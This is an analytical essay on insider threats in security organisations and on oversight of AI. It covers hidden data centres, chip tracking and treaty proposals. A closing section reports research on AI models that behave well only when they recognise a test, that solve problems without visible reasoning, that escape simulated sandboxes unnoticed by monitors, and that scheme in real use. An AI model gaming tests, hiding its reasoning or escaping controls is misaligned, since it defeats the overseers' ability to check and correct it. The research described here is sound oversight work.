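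Even loud warnings can go nowhere. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years, and the FBI had obtained his emails to a suspected terrorist. Bunn and Sagan, drawing on research by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explain why nobody stopped him:

- Removing an officer took a lot of time and trouble, and the army wanted to keep its psychiatrists.
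- Detailed files stayed at each base, which destroyed them when an officer left. The evaluations that followed him were brief and uniformly positive.
- His superiors knew that he would soon transfer to another base and become somebody else's problem.
- Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination.
- Two FBI-led task forces each thought that the other was monitoring his emails.

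A better detector would not have solved any of these problems, so people who want to make threats visible must also make someone responsible for acting on what is detected.

Hindsight can make warning signs look more useful than they are. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. But if one employee in 1,000 is a saboteur and 5% of the others also cause concern, only about one in 50 of the employees who cause concern is a saboteur. A worried supervisor therefore has good reason to talk to the employee but little reason to dismiss them.

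Too many false alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, and reached a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but the guards were slow to check. A new detection system had been raising ten times as many false alarms as the old one. The protesters were outsiders, but an employee planning a theft would have known that the guards were slow to check alarms.

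### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died, and the attacks prompted the government to set up BioWatch. The letters included the words "Death to America", but the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins had helped the FBI to analyse the powder. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

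Bunn and Sagan treat Ivins as the likely sender. They think he wanted to revive interest in anthrax research and would have killed many more people if killing had been his aim. Checking him for terrorist sympathies would have found nothing, because he had none.

The FBI's conclusion remains in dispute, and no court ever tested the case against Ivins. FBI scientists found that the spores in the letters shared several rare mutations with those in a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a National Research Council committee judged that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Other people had access to the flask's contents, and some of Ivins's former colleagues doubt that he could have made the powder without anyone noticing. The FBI also relied on circumstantial evidence, such as Ivins's long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out. It had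 earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him a settlement of $5.8 million.

A laboratory can protect itself without settling this dispute. A rule that nobody may work alone with dangerous germs covers Ivins and all his colleagues. Counting flasks would help much less, because bacteria multiply. A scientist can remove an invisible speck, grow more from it elsewhere and leave the flask looking as full as before.

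### Measures that need no suspect

Several other measures treat all employees alike. One is least privilege, which means giving each person or system only the access its task requires. Hanssen read files on Soviet espionage while he was still on a criminal squad, and later made thousands of searches that had nothing to do with his job. Least privilege would have kept much of this information from him. It would also have given the 1987 task force a short list of people who knew about the lost sources.

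Least privilege would have done less to stop Montes, because she needed secret files on Cuba to do her job. She memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, so guards who searched her bag would have found nothing.

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that no person or system can complete it alone. For example, one clerk adds suppliers to a company's list, another approves their invoices and a third sends the money, so a clerk who invents a supplier can't pay it. The two-person rule is stricter because it requires two people to be present and act together, as when two officers turn separate keys to launch a nuclear missile.

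Some banks make employees take two weeks' leave in a row, which can expose theft even when nobody is suspected. For example, a clerk who steals one customer's payment and covers the gap with the next customer's has to keep doing this. When she goes on leave, whoever takes over her desk may notice that the accounts don't match, but only if the replacement is alert.

Regular inventories can show that something is missing without showing who took it. Managers sometimes rely on tamper seals instead of counting. Bunn and Sagan cite tests of 120 kinds of seal in which the testers defeated every kind, in about five minutes on average, without leaving signs that an ordinary inspection would catch.

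Backups limit the damage when other safeguards fail, but only if somebody has tested them. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores computer code, deleted its main database by mistake. His colleagues found that none of their five backup methods was working reliably. They lost only about six hours of data, because an engineer happened to have made a copy that afternoon. A malicious engineer could have deleted that copy too, so at least one backup should be stored where no single employee can delete it.

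### What a second person adds

Suppose one worker in 1,000 is corrupt, and every payment needs one worker to request it and another to approve it. If corrupt workers are no more likely than anyone else to have a corrupt partner, the chance that both workers in a pair are corrupt is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A company with 10,000 workers would have about 10 corrupt ones, but if it divided its workers into 5,000 pairs, the chance that at least one pair was entirely corrupt would be about 1 in 200.

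This assumes that corrupt workers don't seek each other out and that honest workers always check. The table uses invented percentages to show what happens when honest workers don't always check.

| The second worker | Chance that a corrupt request gets through | Pairs in which the first worker is corrupt and succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Always checks, and is corrupt only by chance | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
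| Is a recruited accomplice 5% of the time | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Gives way to a senior colleague 20% of the time | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Signs without reading half the time | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Does not exist | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Requiring a second worker's signature makes theft a thousand times harder if that worker reads everything, but only halves the risk if he reads half of what he signs. A company can measure how often its staff sign without reading by planting harmless fake requests and counting how many they approve.

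Bunn and Sagan report that insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. Managers can make collusion harder by changing the pairs every day. In the company with 10,000 workers, chance would then put two corrupt workers together about once a year, but neither would know the other was corrupt. A corrupt worker who suggested a theft to his partner for the day would almost always be talking to an honest person.

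Outsiders can also coerce both partners at once. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. Bunn and Sagan recount how the thieves held both managers' families hostage, a threat that worked on both even though the bank had chosen trustworthy people.

Honest checkers can also share a mistake. In 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them about $900 million. Three people had approved the payment, and all three had misunderstood the same software. When approvers share a misunderstanding, three approvals may give little more protection than one, just as several scans may add little if they all look for the same traces of a hacker.

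### What the fraud figures show

Fraud by employees is common enough to measure. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026) analysed 2,402 cases reported by members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners who had investigated them. The median duration was 12 months and the median loss was $104,000. The 5% of frauds that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.1 million.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees. Background checks would have missed most of the culprits, because 88% had never been charged with fraud.

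Losses were lower at organisations that had each of the 18 controls in the survey. The table gives some of them.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
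| Hotline for tips | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

These correlations come from frauds that were caught. ACFE included only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud, so an employee as well hidden as Hanssen was in 1999 would not appear in the data.

Better detection can lower the median recorded loss even if employees steal just as much. Suppose two groups of companies each suffer 100 frauds of $20,000 and 100 of $200,000. The first group has no surprise audits and catches 20 of the small frauds and 60 of the large ones, so its median recorded loss is $200,000. The second group has surprise audits and catches 80 of the small frauds and 60 of the large ones, so its median is $20,000.

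A control that prevents fraud can look harmful for a similar reason. In ACFE's data, the median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $224,000 when two or more worked together. A perfect two-person rule would stop all fraud by people acting alone and leave only fraud by groups, so companies that adopted it would report a higher median loss. Separation of duties isn't among the 18 controls, so the survey doesn't measure how well it works.

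Organisations with one control also tend to have others. Among those with at least 100 employees, 32% had job rotation or compulsory leave, compared with 8% of smaller ones. The larger organisations were also more likely to have each of the other controls. A bank could get better evidence by introducing compulsory leave in a randomly chosen half of its branches and later auditing all branches equally thoroughly.

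### The cost in speed and trust

If a company makes 200 payments a day and each needs a second signature that takes five minutes to check, the checking takes nearly 17 hours of work a day. At $50 an hour, that is about $208,000 a year. Checking only the ten largest payments each day would cost about $10,000 a year, and the checkers would be more likely to read them.

Least privilege can keep information from people who need it. Fort Hood is partly an example, because neither task force could see clearly what the other was doing. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies shared more of their files so that analysts could connect scattered clues. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army analyst in Iraq, used that wider access to copy about 250,000 diplomatic cables and give them to WikiLeaks. An agency can reduce the conflict between sharing files and protecting them by letting staff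 open files outside their usual work if they give a reason, and by having somebody read the access log.

Applying the same rules to everyone avoids accusing anyone, whereas nearly all employees who fail a polygraph screening are innocent. But tiresome rules can cause resentment, which is also dangerous. In the study of computer sabotage, 92% of cases followed a bad work-related experience, such as a demotion or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan recommend dealing with complaints and scrapping useless rules. They cite an estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or worse.

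Spy agencies and nuclear sites often tell their staff that they are a carefully chosen elite, which makes suspicion awkward. Gambling companies assume that any employee might steal, and they accept that some small thefts will happen. Casino dealers show the cameras both sides of their empty hands before leaving the table, and employees count the takings in teams. American drug makers keep opioids in vaults or locked cages, compare the amounts that enter and leave production, and must report significant losses to the government.

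These routines work for casino chips and pills because managers can count them. Casinos also have enough thefts to learn whether their precautions work. A spy agency can't count the secrets that someone like Montes memorizes, and it catches too few spies to learn much about how well its precautions work.

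## Hidden AI development

Governments could try to count AI chips. Most proposals for limiting AI development depend on this, because training a powerful model takes thousands of chips. Sceptics think such limits are futile because somebody will train a dangerous model in secret.

AI developers can keep different things secret. A government with a covert AI project, meaning AI development deliberately hidden from other states, regulators or the public, may conceal the staff and budget as well as the building. An undeclared data centre may have a well-known owner that runs several others openly. A company may also hide only how capable its best model is. Satellite images might reveal the data centre, but they can't show the model's capabilities.

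### Looking for chips and buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compile what outsiders have found out about where AI chips are. The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, has located the data centres that hold 15% of them. It looked only for large sites it could check in public records, so a wider search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't show which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

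Cooling equipment makes a data centre identifiable from above. Analysts measure size in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. A centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers. It stands out because only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket or a hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

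The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test, in which Joshua Clymer used a computer program to find data centres in satellite images. The program found every centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to show that small centres cannot be detected, since a program that detects half of all small centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The test also did not show how well the program would do if owners tried to disguise their buildings.

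Electricity records could help investigators find hidden data centres, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night, and a data centre's owner can generate their own. Sensors can pick up the vibration of machinery underground, but only if somebody already knows roughly where to put them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody hid them, but couldn't rule out hidden centres of 10,000 to 100,000. Intelligence agencies may do better, because these estimates use only public research.

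### What a hidden data centre could train

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Training never keeps chips fully busy, so suppose they run at 40% of capacity. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so in that time 10,000 chips could do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations to train. A data centre at the limit of what satellites can detect could train about thirty such models in a year.

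Proposed treaties set very different limits on how many operations anyone may use to train one model. The strictest limit that Koopmanschap and Barten list is 10²⁴ operations, and others are 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden centre would take to reach each limit.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
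| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites can't enforce the strictest limit on AI training, because computers that fit in a shipping container could exceed it in under a year. Satellites could help enforce the loosest limit, but that limit would let everyone openly train models using 250 times as many operations as DeepSeek-R1.

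Hidden data centres also become more useful as AI methods improve. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in two years, and those would need only as much cooling as a supermarket.

### The proposed halt

The 10²⁴ limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI until somebody can show how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce the halt, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models but would need approval to train a new one with between 10²² and 10²⁴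 operations.

The coalition would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check how their owners use them. If they caught a secret project, coalition members could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then move to disrupt it.

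Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, because a limit on chips becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with each chip. They accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, that the United States would lose its lead, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They also say the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet.

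### Would secret projects make a halt futile?

Some sceptics expect China to sign such an agreement and cheat. One asks what would stop a drug cartel, which has money and knows how to smuggle, from buying up chips and hiring researchers whose work had become illegal. MIRI's researchers answer that owners could still sell chips legally to monitored centres, so they would have less reason to sell to a cartel, and that few people have the necessary skills. One of them guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape inspectors, but argues that this is probably too few for a serious attempt at superintelligence.

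That range is 0.05% to 2.5% of the world's chips. But even 10,000 chips could do more than 100 times the treaty's limit in a year, so the halt can't guarantee that nobody exceeds that limit. A more defensible claim is that a hidden project would take much longer than an open one.

A rough calculation shows how much longer a hidden project would take. Suppose an open project would have used a million chips. A hidden one with 10,000 has a hundredth of the computing power, so it can't match the open project until training methods are a hundred times as efficient. The table compares the recent rate of improvement with a much slower one that research restrictions might achieve.

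| H100-equivalents that escape | Delay if efficiency triples each year | Delay if it improves by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.2 years | 18 years |
| 100,000 | 2.1 years | 9 years |
| 500,000 | 8 months | 2.6 years |

The table assumes that one project gets all the escaped chips, but they would probably be scattered among many owners. It also doesn't account for chips that break. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, a hidden project that couldn't replace them would have about a third left after ten years. Better methods would more than make up for these losses if they improved efficiency by more than about 11% a year.

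So the halt depends at least as much on slowing research as on finding data centres, and research is harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those advances with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. The treaty would let anyone own twice that many without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

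However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important advances give different benefits at different scales. A researcher with eight chips may therefore not know which of his ideas matter. Scher also guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of today's level, though he calls the figure speculative.

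He lists 28 ways to check that researchers are obeying, including interviews, sting operations and resident auditors. He includes polygraphs because a weak signal could prompt a closer look, but they would flag many innocent people, as they do in spy agencies. The methods are more practical while only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the work. But AI systems are taking over more of it, and inspectors would find it much harder to track software that anyone can copy.

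The sceptics are right that limits on chips can't rule out a secret project. But a delay of several years could be valuable if people used it to make AI safer. If efficiency keeps tripling and half a million chips escape the limits, the delay would be only a few months, and the halt would be hard to justify.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed restraining secret AI projects through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. The United States and China would each threaten to sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate the world with superintelligent AI. The sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate to cyberattacks or missile strikes.

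In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that the United States and China could not watch each other well enough. Counting chips and data centres might miss a breakthrough in methods like the ones that helped DeepSeek train R1 cheaply. A breakthrough could also come too fast for spies to report it. And if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack.

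Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is secretly close to superintelligence. If spies would raise the alarm in 60% of cases where the rival is close and 5% of cases where it isn't, 43% of alarms would be false, and 40% of the real projects would go unnoticed. Acting on a false alarm could start a war, so a country would need much better evidence than a company needs before rebuilding its network.

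In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, so it is safer for them to agree in advance on warnings, inspections and gradual steps. The threat of sabotage also gives each country a reason to let inspectors in. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the most dangerous stage, when AI systems do AI research on their own, to take months or years, and they think the data centres it needs are too large and hot to put underground easily.

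This answers the objection that MAIM creates a risk of mistaken attack, but it doesn't show that a threat can stop a project nobody has found. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also points out that the plan is circular, because a country is supposed to secure inspections by threatening to punish violations it can't see without inspections. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place, because those activities are easier to observe.

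MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged machines that Iran used to enrich uranium, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MAIM could still discourage a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, but it would do little to deter one that could succeed with 10,000.

### Controls at the factory

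Few companies can make the hardware a hidden AI project needs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could record every new chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. They wouldn't need to know of any secret project to do this. Nuclear inspectors similarly concentrate on uranium and plutonium. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

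Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread the training of one model across many sites. A project could then split 10,000 chips among ten buildings, each too small to be recognised in satellite images.

The records would have to be very accurate. If inspectors lost track of 1% of today's chips, about 200,000 would be missing. To keep the number below 10,000, they would have to lose fewer than one chip in 2,000. Controls on new chips don't cover the millions that companies have already sold, so the first count matters most. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the technical tools for checking an agreement need years of development, though inspectors who can enter a data centre could often do without them.

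### Defences that work whoever trained the model

A hidden model still has to affect the outside world to do harm, for instance by breaking into a bank's computers or helping someone make a virus. Backups and clean air would reduce the damage whether the model came from a well-known company or a secret project.

Bernardi and colleagues use the example of a phishing attack to show where such measures can help. A company can make its employees' contact details harder for criminals to find, apply least privilege to its most sensitive files, and plant false documents among the real ones to make stolen files less useful.

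They expect this kind of adaptation to become more important as training gets cheaper and governments have to oversee more developers. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

Another kind of preparation makes emergency measures less harmful. If an AI system were spreading through computer networks, a government might want to shut some of them down, but it would hesitate if hospitals and food deliveries depended on them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore recommends preparing society to survive such a shutdown. A country that could manage for a week without its main networks could shut them down on weaker evidence of a threat.

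Scher and colleagues think defences can't replace a halt. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may stay cheap to use and very hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get powerful AI before anyone had protected every hospital and power station. A superintelligent AI might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. These are good reasons not to rely on defences alone, but defences would still help against the many less capable models that somebody could train in secret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats resilience as most important where prevention is difficult.

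There is little evidence that these defences work against AI in particular. Bengio and colleagues report that many are at an early stage or have not been evaluated systematically. They also find that the defences receive little funding compared with AI itself. Britain's AI Security Institute awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting society's systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

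Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, tried to measure how ready Australia is, using figures on its exposure to attacks, its ability to respond and its longer-term plans. They identified possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles, but couldn't tell whether Australia was ready enough because they had no standard to compare the figures with.

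The break-even rule depends on how much a programme would reduce the expected loss. For an AI-caused disaster that would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, a $50 million programme is worth its cost if it removes 5% of the expected loss. Nobody has measured whether a programme aimed only at AI would do that. Protections that also work against ordinary hackers and diseases are easier to justify.

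### A stronger model inside a known company

Chip inspectors could count every chip a company owns and still not know what its best model can do. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an online essay, considers how a company might secretly use a model to speed up its own research until AI surpasses people in every field. The company might fear that its government would take it over or slow it down, or that rivals would work harder if they knew. It could keep selling weaker models, and its data centres would look the same from outside.

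AI development is hard to keep secret while hundreds of employees know about it. But if AI systems did most of the research, the company could let only a few people see it and use AI to watch them for leaks. Investors usually want to see products and customers, and foreign spies might find out anyway, so the essay calls this kind of secrecy somewhat unlikely but plausible.

An employee who did speak out might struggle to be believed, because the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI. The employee would also need legal protection. A California law signed in 2025 forbids leading AI developers from punishing employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

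Scher would add rewards like those of the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The California law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the same percentages would yield at most $300,000 per violation, which is little to someone risking a career at a leading AI company. For people inside a covert state project, Scher suggests asylum for them and their families. Asylum could matter more than money, since a defector did much to expose the Soviet bioweapons programme.

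Outsiders could also work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings from their reports.

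For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used its access to nonpublic data to examine how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

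Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers know that evidence is missing. But they have to trust METR's judgement of it, and METR itself found much of it open to several interpretations.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that these six may see only what falls within an agreed scope, but may tell the public about those limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment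 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

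Even limited access improves on testing a finished model just before its release, the usual practice until recently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public sees it. A visit with a fixed scope and end date can still miss a project that starts later or in another part of the company.

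Embedded evaluators can't help with a government's secret project or a company that refuses to admit them. Even with full access, they could miss a model that deceives its own developers.

### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement about secret AI projects is about numbers that researchers could measure. Clymer's test included only four small data centres, but the world has at least 10,000 centres that use more than a tenth of a megawatt. Researchers could mix pictures of several hundred small centres with pictures of supermarkets and hospitals, after asking some of the centres' owners to disguise their buildings. The results would show how many small centres searchers find and how many supermarkets and hospitals they would want to inspect.

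Governments could also test how well they can track chips by sampling 10,000 from a manufacturer's sales records and trying to find each one. If they couldn't account for 100, the same rate worldwide would leave about 200,000 missing. Some of those would be broken or badly recorded, so investigators would need to follow up before treating them as hidden.

The hardest number to measure is how many chips a dangerous project would need. Governments could run a closely supervised project with as many chips as they think have escaped and see how far it gets, but the project might create the model they want to prevent. A safer test would be to train models no more capable than existing ones and record each year how much computing this takes. If the amount keeps falling threefold a year, the sceptics will soon be right about limits on chips, and governments will have to rely more on research restrictions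 and defences. If it levels off while a dangerous model still needs 100,000 chips, a secret project will need about 100 megawatts, ten times what satellites can already detect when nobody hides the building.

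## Concealed misbehaviour by AI models

Concealed misbehaviour is harmful or forbidden conduct that an AI model hides from the people who test or supervise it. It is hard to observe, even for evaluators who work at the company developing the model, because a model that behaves well only when something about the situation suggests a test can pass every safety test, just as a model that behaves well everywhere would.

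### What a passed test shows

A machine needs no intentions to behave better during tests than in ordinary use, and some machines did so before chatbots existed. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that its engineers had deliberately programmed to detect official emissions tests. The cars met the legal limits during a test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the law allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring the exhaust while they drove the cars on ordinary roads.

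Suppose 10% of AI models behave well only when they recognise a test, and the rest always behave well. If the 10% recognise every test, they always pass, so a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being one of them. If they fail to recognise some tests and misbehave in those, repeated testing will probably catch them. The table shows how likely a model is to be one of them after passing every test so far.

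| Share of tests the model recognises | After 1 test | After 10 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 6.2% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 0.0003% |

This assumes that each test has an independent chance of exposing misbehaviour. If all hundred tests share a feature that lets the model detect that it is being tested, running them all is little more informative than running one.

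Current models often consider whether they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news account of research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's own audit used a narrower measure, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of the audit's transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

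Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Without that information, nobody can tell how much to discount a good result. Testers could estimate the effect by comparing runs that look like tests with similar runs that don't.

### What monitors can still see

Developers also monitor models while they work. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and chain of thought.

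In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to examine how this kind of oversight might weaken. By December AISI had measurements, and in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One of those properties is a model's need to write things down. AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only 6-minute problems. A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider range of tasks and put the likely figure at 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had used data up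 to April 2026 to predict that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused as often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

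In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for what makes models harder to monitor. As indirect measures of this difficulty, they used how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text, the basic skill that developers train. Their control over their reasoning can increase when developers reward them for good results or train them on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

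draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures. If the link holds, monitoring of this kind gets weaker through ordinary progress, without any model or developer trying to weaken it.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this difficulty as reassuring. Only a few months later, according to The Stack, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now".

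Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of other training, and monitoring improved in all three. It is unclear whether the method would work as well on the largest models.

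AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But when a monitor is more likely to miss misbehaviour, finding none is weaker evidence that the model behaved well. The same is true of any search that is unlikely to find its target.

### Incidents that users reported

Tests also can't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* therefore examined 183,420 transcripts, from October 2025 to March 2026, of conversations that users had posted on the social network X. It scored the suspicious ones for credibility and strength of evidence, and removed duplicates. That left 698 incidents in which a model had apparently schemed or done something related, such as ignoring a direct instruction. None was catastrophic, though some users lost important files.

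Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But more people were also giving AI systems longer tasks and more access, and the study didn't count the conversations that went well, so its figures can't show whether the average conversation became riskier.

Users can post only what they notice, so the data would not include cases where a model successfully deceived its user. The count is good evidence that such behaviour happens outside laboratories, but poor evidence of how common well-hidden cases are.

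### Probes

Some researchers look inside the model instead of reading what it writes. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. To build one, researchers record the numbers while a model is being honest and while it is being deceptive, then average each group. The probe then scores a new case by which average it is closer to.

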